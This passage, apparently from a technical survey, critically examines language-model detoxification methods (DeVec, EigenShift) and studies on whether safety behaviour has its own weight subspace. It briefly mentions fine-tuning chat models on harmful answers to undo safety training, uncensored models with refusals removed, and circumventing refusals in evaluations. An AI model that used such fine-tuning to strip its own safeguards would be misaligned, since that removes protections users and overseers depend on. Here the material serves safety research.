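The main text of the DeVec paper mentions seven downloaded models, but the appendix lists ten:

| Model in the pool | Training data |
|---|---|
| Odia | 180,000 instructions |
| Dolphin | Instructions with GPT-written answers, "uncensored" |
| EMMA-500 | 74 billion tokens in 500 languages |
| UltraChat | Filtered conversations |
| UltraFeedback | Preferences between answers |
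| Llama 2 Chat | Meta's own dialogue training |
| Llama 2 Chat Uncensored | Unfiltered conversations |
| Physics | 20,000 problems with solutions |
| Asclepius | Clinical notes |
| Roman Empire | Questions and answers |

Damirchi and colleagues built the toxicity-specific component from seven selections of these models and subtracted each version at a range of strengths. The full pool gave the best balance between low toxicity and control scores. A pool of only the two Llama 2 Chat models lowered control scores the most. They conclude that accuracy falls more slowly with a larger pool because it isolates the toxic information better.

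A simpler effect could produce the same pattern. If each added model takes more out of the toxic delta, less remains to subtract, and a given λ does less harm. Halving any delta would also halve the speed at which accuracy falls as λ rises. It would be more useful to compare the pools at equal toxicity. The researchers' remark about the best balance suggests that the full pool would still do best, but they give no figures.

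Pool size cannot fully explain the results either. One of the seven pools contained only Meta's chat model, so the worst pool was not the smallest. Adding the uncensored version apparently made the result worse, and neither reading of "shared" fully explains why. If the overlaps are chained, a second model should weaken protection, but then the ten-model pool should do worst. If the overlaps accumulate, a second model should help. What the models learned may matter more than how many there are.

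The threshold experiment gives better support for the split. As the threshold rises, DeVec classifies fewer directions as shared, and in the limit it becomes plain subtraction of the same toxic delta. With a high threshold, control scores fell sharply as λ grew, and toxicity fell less than it did with lower thresholds. A high threshold subtracts more of the delta, so it would have reduced toxicity faster if DeVec worked only by shrinking the delta. It did not, which suggests the protected directions matter for general skill. However, broken text can score as toxic, as it did after gradient ascent on GPT-2 Large.

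At a threshold of 0.8, control scores stayed stable but toxicity remained higher, even at strengths of 4.5 to 5. Damirchi and colleagues chose 0.85 as the compromise. The two thresholds correspond to angles of 26.6 and 22.8 degrees, less than four degrees apart. In their artificial test, the eigenvalues formed two widely separated clusters, so any threshold between them would have given the same split. With real deltas, moving from 0.8 to 0.85 changed the results, which suggests that many directions lie in between, with no natural boundary between shared and unique.

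The strengths are also unusually high. If λ = 5 is needed, the toxicity-specific component probably makes up a small part of the toxic delta or has a weak effect. The paper does not state which strengths produced the main results, or whether the researchers chose them using separate data.

### What chat and uncensored models share with a toxic one

At least three of the ten models in the pool are directly related to toxicity, although Damirchi and colleagues describe the pool as unrelated to toxic text. Their description is reasonable for the models fine-tuned on physics problems and the Roman Empire.

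Meta trained Llama 2 Chat to be polite and to refuse harmful requests, so its delta may move the model along the same directions as the toxic delta, but with the opposite sign. DeVec ignores this difference because a subspace has no sign. Suppose toxic training moves the output by −3 along some direction of politeness and chat training moves it by +2. Both column spaces contain that direction, so its eigenvalue is 1, and DeVec leaves the toxic delta's −3 out of the subtraction. If the chat delta were the exact opposite of the toxic one, DeVec would subtract nothing. Methods that subtract opposite fine-tunes use this contrast to identify the behaviour, and Ext-Sub would treat two opposite rows as having nothing in common.

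The uncensored models raise the reverse problem. *Dolphin*, Hartford's page for one of them, describes removing refusals and "alignment" from the training data and warns that the model will comply even with unethical requests. Such a model could share with a toxic fine-tune a tendency to continue any text, however offensive, and DeVec would protect that tendency as general skill. The effect may be small, since the training data are mostly ordinary instructions and the original Llama 2 already had little tendency to refuse.

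Despite both problems, the edit reduced toxicity on ToxiGen from 79.1 to 32.1. But some of the remaining toxicity could come from directions that DeVec protected because the pool included three chat models. Rebuilding the pool without these models would test this, and all of them are public.

The pool also appears to have no member trained mainly on short statements about ethnic, religious or sexual minorities, which is what ToxiGen contains. DeVec is therefore likely to treat whatever the toxic delta learned about discussing these groups as toxicity-specific, and subtracting it could make the model worse at discussing them politely. The four control tasks would hardly measure this loss. One remedy would be to add a fine-tune on ToxiGen's non-toxic statements, which would share the toxic delta's subjects and format without its hostility.

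## Finding toxic directions in the output layer by singular value decomposition

Ext-Sub, Ethos and DeVec all begin by fine-tuning a model on toxic text. *Redefining Experts* (Shaik, Mazhar and colleagues, 2025) introduces EigenShift, which skips that step. EigenShift applies SVD to the last layer of the original model and weakens the directions most associated with generating toxic text. Ethos also uses SVD, but to filter a toxic delta, which EigenShift never produces. In effect, EigenShift treats every direction it leaves unchanged as general skill.

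EigenShift lowered toxicity by 9% to 79% in the five models in the main comparison. But the LLaMA-2 result required deleting a quarter of the layer's directions, so it is doubtful that the method found a few specifically toxic directions.

### From hidden state to words

The model condenses the text into a list of numbers called the hidden state, h, which has 4,096 entries in LLaMA-2 7B. The output layer is a matrix W with one row for each of the 32,000 tokens in the vocabulary. Multiplying W by h gives each token a score.

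Because each row belongs to a token, directions in this matrix are easier to link to words than directions in the inner layers, as *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (2025) points out. SVD breaks the scores into one piece per direction:

Wh = σ₁(v₁·h)u₁ + σ₂(v₂·h)u₂ + …

Here v·h is how far the hidden state extends along v, the entries of u are how much that raises or lowers each token's score, and σ is the singular value. Shaik and colleagues hypothesize that some of these directions represent choices such as being rude or asserting dominance.

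### Scoring and damping the directions

EigenShift takes five steps.

1. Have the model continue openings from RealToxicityPrompts, and mark the toxic tokens with a classifier.
2. Record the hidden state just before each toxic token, and collect other hidden states from non-toxic text.
3. Score each direction by the difference between the two averages: Δᵢ = average of vᵢ·h before toxic tokens − average of vᵢ·h in non-toxic text.
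4. Take the k directions with the highest scores and multiply their singular values by a factor α below 1.
5. Multiply the pieces back together and put the new matrix into the model.

A factor of 0.9 weakens a direction by a tenth, and a factor of 0 deletes it. If P is the projection onto the chosen directions, the result is

W_new = W − (1 − α)WP.

This subtracts part of the original matrix with strength 1 − α, whereas plain subtraction removes something the model learned from toxic text.

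The score doesn't measure how much ordinary text uses a direction. Suppose v₁·h averages 5.0 before toxic tokens and 4.0 in ordinary text, while v₂·h averages 0.8 and 0. The first direction gets the higher score (1.0 against 0.8), but deleting it would remove a large component that ordinary text also uses, while deleting the second would leave the average h in ordinary text unchanged.

The formula also depends on the sign of each v, which is arbitrary because reversing both u and v leaves the matrix unchanged. Reversing v reverses the sign of Δ, which can move a direction from the top of the ranking to the bottom. If the ranking follows the published formula, EigenShift therefore misses about half of the directions most strongly associated with toxicity. Ranking by the absolute value of Δ would fix this.

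### Why not single neurons?

Earlier methods weaken individual neurons, each of which produces a single number. They choose neurons by AUROC, the probability that a neuron responds more strongly to a random toxic text than to a random non-toxic one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

Shaik and colleagues tested this approach on Jigsaw, which has 63,978 English Wikipedia comments, and ToxiCN, which has 12,011 posts from the Chinese forum Tieba. They compared neurons with whole layers, grouping each layer's outputs into two clusters and checking how well the clusters separated toxic from non-toxic text. On Jigsaw, the average AUROC was 0.547 for neurons and 0.633 for layers. On ToxiCN, it was 0.569 for neurons and 0.610 for layers. In Llama 3.1, 18.6% of neurons scored above 0.5, but only 7.1% scored above 0.55.

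They conclude that single neurons are unreliable indicators of toxicity. They also argue that methods that edit neurons suppress those that detect toxic text along with those that produce it, and that changes to early layers disrupt all the later ones. This last point is a good reason to edit the output layer, since no later layer can amplify the damage.

The detection tests don't show that singular directions are better than neurons. v·h is a single number, like a neuron's output, and Shaik and colleagues report no AUROC for it. The layers that detected toxicity best were in the middle and later parts of the models, not at the very end. Shaik and colleagues didn't use Jigsaw or ToxiCN to test the edit, so the case for singular directions depends on the results below.

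### Toxicity and perplexity

Shaik and colleagues measured toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts and perplexity on English Wikipedia. They compared EigenShift with three neuron methods. Det-0 sets the selected neurons to zero, Damp scales them all down by the same factor, and Aura weakens each one according to its AUROC. On LLaMA-2, Det-0 and Damp removed almost all toxicity but raised perplexity from 6 to 43,517 and 742, respectively. The models no longer wrote usable text, which left Aura as the only serious competitor to EigenShift.

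| Model | Toxicity, original | EigenShift | Aura | Perplexity, original | EigenShift | Aura |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B | 11.13% | 4.71% | 3.59% | 6.23 | 9.84 | 19.30 |
| Mistral 7B | 9.89% | 4.65% | 6.75% | 6.26 | 9.89 | 8.26 |
| Falcon 7B | 9.74% | 3.24% | 2.91% | 8.99 | 9.33 | 10.29 |
| MPT 7B | 11.13% | 2.33% | 2.83% | 6.80 | 6.90 | 7.66 |
| GPT-2 XL | 8.80% | 8.01% | 8.10% | 22.14 | 21.97 | 20.64 |

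EigenShift did better than Aura on MPT, with lower toxicity and lower perplexity. It barely reduced toxicity in GPT-2 XL. In the larger LLaMA-70B, it reduced toxicity from 11.2% to 5.5%, while perplexity rose only from 4.49 to 4.70.

Aura may have been weaker here than in its original tests. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar, 2026) cites a perplexity increase of 0.72 for Aura, compared with the 13-point rise on LLaMA-2.

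To rank the methods, Shaik and colleagues combine the fraction of toxicity removed, T, with the relative change in perplexity, P:

score = harmonic mean of T and 1/(1 + |P|).

EigenShift has the highest reported score on four of the five models, and Aura has the highest on MPT. But Aura's lead comes from an arithmetic error. The paper's table lists a drop from 11.13% to 2.83% as a 99.75% reduction, when it is 75%. Correcting this lowers Aura's score from 94 to 81, below EigenShift's 88.

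The score penalizes damage to fluency only lightly. On LLaMA-2, perplexity rose from 6.23 to 9.84, which means the typical probability of the correct next token fell by 37%. Shaik and colleagues call this change minimal.

### A quarter of the layer

Their appendix gives results for LLaMA-2 at many other settings. The last row here is the one in the main comparison.

| Factor α | Directions changed, out of 4,096 | Toxicity | Perplexity |
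|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0 | 11.13% | 6.23 |
| 0.9 | 5 | 9.28% | 6.23 |
| 0 | 5 | 9.42% | 6.24 |
| 0 | 41 | 9.37% | 6.26 |
| 0 | 410 | 9.21% | 6.75 |
| 0.9 | 1,024 | 8.97% | 6.23 |
| 0.5 | 1,024 | 7.27% | 6.76 |
| 0 | 1,024 | 4.71% | 9.84 |

Weakening five directions by a tenth lowers measured toxicity from 11.13% to 9.28%, and deleting the same five, or even 410, gives almost the same figure. Because the drop doesn't grow with the strength of these edits, it probably comes from something else, such as a difference in how the unedited model was sampled. If the unedited model's true toxicity is about 9.3%, the strongest edit cut toxicity by about half rather than by 58%.

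The ranking doesn't seem to put the most important directions first. Deleting the top 410 hardly changed toxicity, while deleting the next 614 as well lowered it by 4.5 points. One explanation is that the score is a poor guide to which directions produce toxic words. Another is that many directions contribute to the same words, so the model keeps producing them until most of that contribution is gone. Halving 1,024 directions removed more toxicity than deleting 410, at the same perplexity. This fits the second explanation and counts against the idea that a small set of directions causes the toxicity.

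As with DeVec, there is no random control. Deleting 1,024 random directions would show how much of the drop comes from simply weakening the layer.

The damage from deleting a direction is also hard to predict from its singular value. Xu (2026), in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, changed the hidden states of ten models along the 5% of output-layer directions with the smallest singular values. These changes moved the token scores less than random changes of the same length did, but increased the prediction error several times as much. Xu found that these directions account for much of the difference in score between the model's leading candidates, such as "cup" and "glass" after "She poured the milk into the". Xu's matrix also includes the weights of the final normalization step, so its directions may not match EigenShift's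 exactly. Still, a quarter of all directions could easily include some that separate such close candidates.

### What "preserved" language ability means

Shaik and colleagues aimed to preserve "linguistic competence", which they measured mainly by perplexity. They also tested five models on three MMLU subjects: algebra, logical fallacies and US foreign policy. No score changed by more than three points. LLaMA, for example, fell from 35% to 34% in algebra and from 59% to 58% in foreign policy.

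The MMLU scores are only limited evidence that the edit preserved the models' abilities. GPT-2, Falcon and MPT scored between 18% and 32% before and after the edit, near the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so they had little measurable ability to lose. MMLU also usually tests only a model's choice among four letters. An edit to the output layer could make the model worse at choosing words in a paragraph without affecting that choice.

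In *Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) reran EigenShift with its official code and used seven tests of reasoning, reading and common sense. Their toxicity figures start much higher because they are average Detoxify scores on challenging prompts.

| Model | Toxicity score, original | EigenShift | Perplexity, original | EigenShift | Average accuracy, original | EigenShift |
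|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 50.4 | 34.6 | 7.71 | 11.60 | 69.6% | 66.3% |
| Mistral 7B, instruction-tuned | 39.3 | 24.6 | 8.96 | 13.21 | 68.6% | 67.2% |
| GPT-J 6B | 50.9 | 44.8 | 13.35 | 25.54 | 55.4% | 52.6% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 54.3 | 54.9 | 30.01 | 30.02 | 43.3% | 43.2% |

The rerun confirms that EigenShift reduces toxicity in Mistral, but it also shows a loss of about three points of accuracy in two models.

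Singh and colleagues were comparing EigenShift with their own method, so they had a stake in the result. Their method replaces the hidden state h with h − βPh just before the output layer. By the formula for W_new, this has the same effect as EigenShift with β in place of 1 − α, so the two methods differ only in which directions they choose and how strongly they weaken them. Singh and colleagues choose the directions that would most change the probability of toxic tokens. With 1,024 directions at half strength, their edit lowered Mistral's toxicity to 31.4 and raised perplexity only to 9.19, with an average accuracy of 70.0%. The singular directions of the output layer therefore seem poorly suited to isolating toxicity, at least in Mistral.

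### Do the directions match groups of words?

Miyashita (2026), in *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!*, examined the 30 largest singular directions in GPT-OSS-120B, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-1.5B. For each direction, Miyashita listed the 20 tokens with the highest entries in u and measured the average cosine similarity between their rows in the output matrix.

Many directions match recognizable groups of tokens. In GPT-OSS-120B, the largest direction favours punctuation and small words such as "and" and "the", while others favour software terms or numbers. Gemma has a direction for adverbs such as "ironically" and "inevitably", and several for English spellings from before the nineteenth century, with similarities near 0.9. Some of Qwen's most coherent directions correspond to Korean characters. Most of these groups reflect script, spelling, grammar or subject. The adverbs come closest to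 expressing an attitude, but none of the published groups suggests rudeness.

Miyashita found offensive vocabulary only in Qwen, in several directions with similarities below 0.20. The offensive tokens were mixed with words from unrelated subjects, so weakening one of these directions would probably suppress harmless words too. The same directions appeared before and after instruction tuning. Miyashita withheld the token lists, judging them inappropriate for publication, so it is unclear whether the words are insults or other objectionable material.

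Miyashita found no such directions in the other two models, but this is weak evidence that there are none. He examined only 30 of the more than 2,000 directions in each model, and looked only at the tokens with the highest entries. The tokens with the lowest entries matter just as much, because the sign of a direction is arbitrary.

### Toxic meaning in ordinary words

An output-layer edit can make a slur less likely, but it does not change how earlier layers process the same text. If those layers steer the model toward a hostile claim about a minority, the model may still express it in words that are also common in harmless writing. This is an inference from how the output layer works, because neither Shaik and colleagues nor Singh and colleagues tested EigenShift separately on hateful text without slurs.

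The published examples fit the inference. Given an opening about the alleged ringleader of a group, the original model wrote that the men had allegedly raped a 15-year-old girl. After EigenShift, it wrote that they were allegedly involved in her assault. The second version describes the same event more vaguely, which would be a loss in a news report. With Singh and colleagues' method, Mistral's output changed from an obscene phrase about a woman being full of something to "full of it". The toxicity score fell from 0.93 to below 0.001, although the new phrase is a milder form of the same insult.

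The edit is more flexible than a list of banned words because its effect on each token depends on the hidden state, and therefore on context. *Word Embeddings Are Steers for Language Models* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2023) compared a learned transformation of GPT-2's output layer with a "soft blacklist", which learns a fixed adjustment for each token. The probability of toxic output was 9% with the transformation, 15% with the blacklist, and 52% for unedited GPT-2. Since fixed adjustments to individual tokens did so well, the test probably measures avoidance of toxic words more than avoidance of toxic meaning.

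The closest test of whether hostile meaning remains after EigenShift used DExperts, which also acts on the model's output scores. With DExperts, Surana and colleagues found no toxic continuations on RealToxicityPrompts but 1.5% on ToxiGen, whose hateful statements mostly avoid slurs. They report no ToxiGen result for unedited GPT-2, so it is unknown how much DExperts reduced toxicity on those prompts. They also scored the text with Perspective API, which they acknowledge may miss implicit hate. According to *IF-GUIDE* (2025), Detoxify has a similar weakness because its training data are mostly explicit. *IF-GUIDE* instead uses a classifier fine-tuned to detect implicit toxicity. Using that classifier to score EigenShift's continuations of ToxiGen prompts would test whether hostile meaning remains after the edit.

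## Tests of whether harmful behaviour has a weight subspace of its own

EigenShift and the methods that split a toxic delta can spare general skill only if toxicity uses weights or directions that ordinary language does not need. Several defences rely on a related assumption about safety training, that a chat model's safety lies in a subspace of its weights that projection can protect or restore. In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) looked for such a subspace in five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters and did not find one.

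Their main candidate came from the alignment update, the difference between a base model and the chat model that its developer made from it. As in DeVec, the SVD of this difference gives output directions for each weight matrix, and the k largest of them define a projector P. It splits any later fine-tuning update Δ into two parts:

Δ = PΔ + (I − P)Δ.

The first part lies inside the candidate subspace and the second outside it. Adding each part alone to the chat model shows what it does. The controls use k random directions from the same SVD, or the top directions of a random matrix, in place of the k largest directions.

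### Keeping half of an update

In the first experiment, they fine-tuned each chat model separately on 20,000 mathematics problems and on 4,000 harmful answers from BeaverTails, a collection of questions and answers with safety labels. They measured usefulness by accuracy on GSM8K, and harmfulness by having GPT-4o-mini rate the model's answers to the harmful requests in AdvBench from 1 (least harmful) to 5.

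The energy-kept ratio measures how much of an update lies inside the candidate subspace:

energy kept = ‖PΔ‖² / ‖Δ‖²,

where ‖·‖² is the sum of squared entries. If an update has rows (3, 0) and (0, 4), a subspace containing only the first output keeps 9/25, or 36%. In a square matrix, a random half of the directions keeps about 50% on average. If harmful training worked mainly through the alignment directions, those directions would keep much more of the harmful update than of the mathematics update. They did not. For both updates, the ratio rose in a straight line with the number of directions, and the alignment directions kept no more than random ones.

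The alignment directions did have more effect, though. The table shows the results when Ponkshe and colleagues kept only half of the directions. The "random" columns are the two controls.

| Model | Maths, chat model | Maths, whole update | Maths, top half | Maths, random halves | Harm, chat model | Harm, whole update | Harm, top half | Harm, random halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 47% | 61% | 55% | 53%, 53% | 1.55 | 2.09 | 1.92 | 1.78, 1.74 |
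| Qwen 2.5 3B | 61% | 72% | 65% | 64%, 64% | 1.47 | 2.16 | 1.81 | 1.62, 1.66 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 74% | 81% | 76% | 74%, 75% | 1.30 | 2.12 | 1.66 | 1.53, 1.48 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13% | 36% | 25% | 23%, 22% | 2.80 | 4.07 | 3.51 | 3.37, 3.34 |
| Llama 2 7B | 20% | 30% | 26% | 25%, 25% | 1.74 | 3.41 | 2.61 | 2.09, 2.15 |

In every model, the top half of the alignment directions accounted for more of the mathematics gain and more of the added harm than a random half. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that updates in these directions change behaviour strongly, whatever the model is being trained on.

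However, the alignment directions may matter somewhat more for harm than for mathematics. In Llama 2, the top half carried 52% of the added harm, while the random halves carried 21% and 25%. The top half carried 60% of the mathematics gain, and each random half carried 50%. Averaged over the five models, the top half's advantage was 23 percentage points for harm and 13 for mathematics. But the underlying differences in mathematics are only one to three points on a test of about 1,300 problems, which could easily be chance.

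A small safety subspace looks unlikely on this evidence. Keeping the top 1% of directions in Llama 2 raised the harm score only from 1.74 to 1.81, while the whole update raised it to 3.41.

The researchers also built candidates from narrower safety tuning, by training base models only on the safe BeaverTails answers. This was a weaker test because the tuned models solved few mathematics problems and harmful training made them only slightly more harmful. Llama 2, for example, solved 2.4% of the problems after safety tuning, and harmful training then raised its harm score from 3.54 to 3.84.

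### Removing harm from a mixed update

The second experiment is closer to detoxification. Ponkshe and colleagues fine-tuned the chat models on a mixture of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful answers, then tried to remove the harmful part of the resulting update by projecting out the alignment directions.

If harm had its own subspace, projecting that subspace out of the update would return the harm score to the chat model's level and leave the mathematics gain intact. If the projection instead removed the same share of the harm and the mathematics gain, it would do no more than scaling down the whole update. Ponkshe and colleagues report the second pattern: both scores fell as they removed more directions. Removing the alignment directions lowered the mathematics score more than removing random ones did, without reducing harm any faster.

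The tables for this experiment are labelled as keeping the part inside the subspace, and the scores rise with the number of directions, so the tables appear to show results for that part. On that reading, the apparent selectivity in Llama 2 disappears. The top half gave a harm score of 2.15, the random halves gave 2.09 and 2.15, and accuracy was 25% to 26% in all three cases.

The results differ across the other models. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the top half had a higher harm score than the random halves (1.60 against 1.46 and 1.48) at almost the same accuracy, and the two smaller Qwen models tended the same way. In Llama 3.2 1B, the top half instead scored higher on mathematics (25% against 22%), and its harm score fell between those of the two random halves. A real safety subspace should produce the same pattern in every model.

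One result suggests caution about small differences. When the researchers kept 99% of the directions in Qwen 2.5 7B, the harm score was between 1.63 and 1.67, compared with 1.96 for the whole mixed update. Discarding 1% of an update, even at random, should not remove nearly half of the added harm. Rounding is one possible cause, because the models stored numbers in a 16-bit format with only two or three significant digits, and gentle fine-tuning changes most weights very little. Rounding would affect the alignment directions and the random ones alike, so it need not bias the comparison between them.

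On two Qwen models, MMLU scores stayed within about a point at every projection setting, and the models refused only 3% to 6% of harmless requests, so general collapse or indiscriminate refusal is unlikely to explain the falling harm scores. Projecting one layer at a time in Qwen 2.5 1.5B revealed no layer with a clean split. The pattern also held for a Llama 3.2 1B model that the researchers had made safer with DPO.

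### Overlap between updates

The alignment directions might simply be the wrong place to look. In the third experiment, Ponkshe and colleagues therefore compared the updates with each other. For each update, they took the fewest output directions that held a chosen share of its energy. With the two sets of directions as the columns of Q₁ and Q₂, and k₁ and k₂ as the numbers of columns, the overlap is

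overlap = ‖Q₁ᵀQ₂‖² / min(k₁, k₂).

The overlap is 0 if the two subspaces are orthogonal and 1 if the smaller lies inside the larger. It also equals the average of the squared cosines that DeVec compares with its threshold. Two random subspaces of a d-dimensional space, with dimensions k₁ and k₂, have an expected overlap of max(k₁, k₂)/d, so two random sets of 400 directions out of 4,096 would overlap by about 10% by chance.

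Alignment training and harmful training push safety in opposite directions. If safety had its own subspace, both updates should use it and overlap strongly. Every pair of updates overlapped more than chance predicts, but the mathematics and harmful updates overlapped the most. The alignment and harmful updates were not the pair that overlapped the most in any layer of any model.

Part of this result may come from how the researchers made the updates. The mathematics and harmful fine-tunes both started from the chat model and used the same training settings, whereas the alignment update came from the developer's much longer training. The results for the safety-tuned models are harder to explain this way, because there the mathematics update overlapped most with the safety update, even though the safety and harmful updates both came from training on BeaverTails.

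The measure also covers only output directions. Suppose a toxic delta and a reference delta are

T = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ and R = u₁v₁ᵀ − u₂v₂ᵀ.

T and R both write to u₁ and u₂, so their overlap is 1, but subtracting them leaves only the part where they differ, T − R = 2u₂v₂ᵀ. A high overlap is therefore a serious problem for a method that separates whole output directions, as DeVec does, but not for one that subtracts matched fine-tunes.

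### Do harmful prompts activate their own directions?

Weight updates might overlap even if the model processes harmful text separately from other text, so Ponkshe and colleagues compared activations in their fourth experiment. They gave the models 5,000 prompts from each of a mathematics collection, BeaverTails and ToxiGen, recorded the activations at the last generated token, and calculated the same overlap measure between prompt sets.

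The two harmful sets did not consistently overlap more with each other than with mathematics. In some models, a harmful set overlapped more with mathematics than with the other harmful set. Using earlier tokens did not change the result, nor did replacing the mathematics prompts with harmless requests from a collection about refusals.

This is the only one of the four experiments that uses text like the text used to train toxic deltas, but it can't rule out a useful toxic direction. If two sets of signals shared 99 of 100 main directions, their overlap would be at least 0.99, yet the remaining direction could still distinguish them perfectly. Model Surgery's probe detects most toxic comments with one direction. Ponkshe and colleagues accept that single directions can control refusal in a particular model, but argue against the stronger claim that a stable subspace holds only safety.

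### How much carries over to toxic deltas

The evidence against a clean split applies most strongly to DeVec. Its pool includes Llama 2 Chat, whose alignment update is the one Ponkshe and colleagues tested on Llama 2 7B. They found that the update's main directions strengthen whatever a later fine-tune teaches. Since DeVec protects directions that the toxic delta shares with such models, it may protect directions that are influential rather than harmless. Toxic and non-toxic comments also have far more in common than mathematics and harmful instructions do, and the theorem on subtraction gives no guarantee for closely aligned tasks.

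*You Snooze, You Lose* (2026) also found no common safety direction in the weights, even though every update had the same purpose. The study took LoRA modules for eight subjects and retrained each with safety data added. If safety had one direction in the weights, the change from the original module to the safer one would look similar across subjects. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the average cosine between these changes was 0.028, while each module and its own safer version had an average cosine of 0.207. The weight changes differed across subjects even though their effects on the model's internal signals were shared. A toxic delta trained on news comments may therefore be a poor guide to the weights behind toxic text on other subjects.

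However, there are good reasons not to apply the result directly to detoxification. In the experiments by Ponkshe and colleagues, harm meant helping with a dangerous request, which a model can do in polite language. Usefulness meant newly learned mathematics, while detoxification aims to preserve grammar and knowledge the model already had. Alignment training also teaches a model to follow instructions as well as to refuse some of them, so it is unsurprising that its main directions serve general purposes. A direct test would fine-tune a model on a mix of toxic and non-toxic comments about the same subjects, then look for a projection that removes abuse from the resulting delta without removing comment style.

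The type of fine-tuning may matter too. Ponkshe and colleagues trained all the weights, whereas most toxic deltas are LoRA modules. Mou, Zhou and colleagues (*Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, 2025) tested both methods when teaching models to refuse. For each weight matrix, they compared the eight main input directions of the update with those of the original weights. The largest cosine was typically below 0.1 for LoRA and above 0.4 for full fine-tuning. Both methods nearly eliminated harmful answers from Llama 3.1 8B, but full fine-tuning lowered the model's MMLU score from 54.5 to 9.3, while LoRA lowered it only to 53.5.

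This suggests that refusal is separate from the model's existing abilities, at least in LoRA modules. But Mou and colleagues compared the refusal update with the model's original weights, not with an update from ordinary text, so their result does not show that two LoRA modules would store different skills separately. Modules for finance and programming also overlapped more with the original weights than the refusal module did. A toxic module may be more like those two than like the refusal module, since it has to learn subjects as well as a tone.

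Other researchers report that safety does have a simple structure. *Safety at One Shot* (2026) found that different refusal examples push a model's weights in nearly the same few directions, so a single example can restore much of the safety that fine-tuning removed. Ordinary skills could rely on those same directions, though. *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (Zhang and colleagues, 2026) more directly challenges the idea that safety must reduce usefulness. After mathematics training, Llama 2 Chat had a harm score of 3.6% with the paper's subspace method, compared with 14.4% with an earlier defence, and its mathematics accuracy was 28% rather than 26%. However, the method protects a model during fine-tuning, which may be easier than separating the parts of a finished delta. *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (2026) instead treats safety and general learning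 as entangled in the usual weights, and rewrites the weights in another form before trying to separate the two.

### Single weights instead of whole directions

The best evidence that harmful behaviour is separable comes from individual weights. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, scored every weight w in a model by

score = w × ∂L/∂w,

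where L is the model's prediction error on harmful answers. A negative score means that setting the weight to zero should make those answers less likely. They listed the weights with the most negative scores, took out any that mattered for ordinary instructions, and set the rest to zero.

The edit changed only about 0.0005% to 0.001% of the weights, or 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion. Harmful answers dropped sharply, even when the researchers used tricks to get past the model's refusals. Most general abilities survived. Instruction following declined the most, partly because the edited models refused more harmless requests. Changing weights chosen from examples of malware also reduced hate speech. Changing the next weights on the list, or random weights of similar size, did not have the same effect. The method failed to separate factual knowledge in the same way.

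These findings are compatible with those of Ponkshe and colleagues, because a few harmful connections could be spread over many output directions that the model also uses for ordinary text. In a matrix with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, each weight connects one input to one output, whereas projecting out an output direction affects the contributions of all 4,096 inputs.

Orgad and colleagues found this separation mainly in models with safety training. In the OLMo 3 7B series, which has public checkpoints from each stage of training, harmful generation, considered apart from refusal, became separable from general ability only after DPO. Most tests of toxic deltas used models without such training, including GPT-2, OPT and the base versions of LLaMA and Llama 2. Even in aligned models, the edit did not erase the underlying knowledge, since fine-tuning on harmful examples largely restored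 the behaviour. When they prevented an edited model from refusing, it often answered harmful requests with incoherent text, which would be unsatisfactory for detoxification.

### Recovering the subspace with a sparse autoencoder

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) argue in *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation* that the safety subspace exists but is hard to find in a model's ordinary coordinates. They are in effect replying to Ponkshe and colleagues, although they do not cite them and their theory concerns internal signals rather than weight deltas.

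A model may represent more concepts than its signals have dimensions, so each number in a signal contributes to several concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the signal as a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Ideally, each feature represents one concept and has its own direction in the original signal.

Suppose r concepts distinguish safe answers from unsafe ones, and S is the r-dimensional subspace they span. The simplest method in the original space subtracts the average signal for unsafe answers from the average for safe ones and uses the resulting vector. With P_S as the projector onto S and P_δ as the projector onto that vector, the squared recovery error is

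‖P_δ − P_S‖² = 1 + r − 2 = r − 1.

The 1 and the r are the dimensions of the two subspaces, and the 2 comes from the vector lying entirely inside S. The error is therefore √(r − 1), however much data the researchers collect. With the autoencoder, they instead select every feature whose average differs between the two groups and take the directions of those features. The error is then at most

2√r·ν / (σ₀ − √r·ν),

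where ν is the largest error in a feature's direction, and σ₀ is small when some of the concepts have nearly the same direction. For r = 4, σ₀ = 0.5 and ν = 0.05, this limit is 0.5, compared with √3, or about 1.73, in the original space.

The theorem does not show that every method in the original space must fail, because the error floor comes from using one vector to estimate several dimensions. There is no floor when r = 1. If r is larger, a method could compare several kinds of unsafe answer, get a different vector from each, and recover more of S without an autoencoder.

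The proof for the autoencoder also needs strong assumptions:

- The r safety concepts differ on average between safe and unsafe answers, and no other concept differs at all.
- Each concept has its own feature, with little interference from other concepts and a limited reconstruction error.
- The directions of the safety concepts are independent of each other, and the autoencoder's directions match them closely.

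The first assumption includes much of what Ponkshe and colleagues dispute. It would also fail for ordinary toxic comments. These over-represent some subjects, so the method would select features for those subjects as well as for abuse. Even the published examples of safety features include data privacy, legal regulations and research ethics, which a model needs for ordinary conversation.

Wang, Ma and colleagues use the selected directions as starting values for the B matrix of a LoRA module, which they then train to refuse harmful requests. On Gemma 2 9B, the resulting model safely answered 99.6% of test requests, compared with 92.4% for ordinary LoRA, and did better on general abilities. Strengthening the selected features cut the toxicity of the model's output by up to 32%, and weakening them increased it, so the features affect toxic text. But better starting values for refusal training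 are not evidence that the same features could split a toxic delta. The directions also shift during training, so the finished module does not stay inside the subspace the theory describes.

### Toxicity across layers

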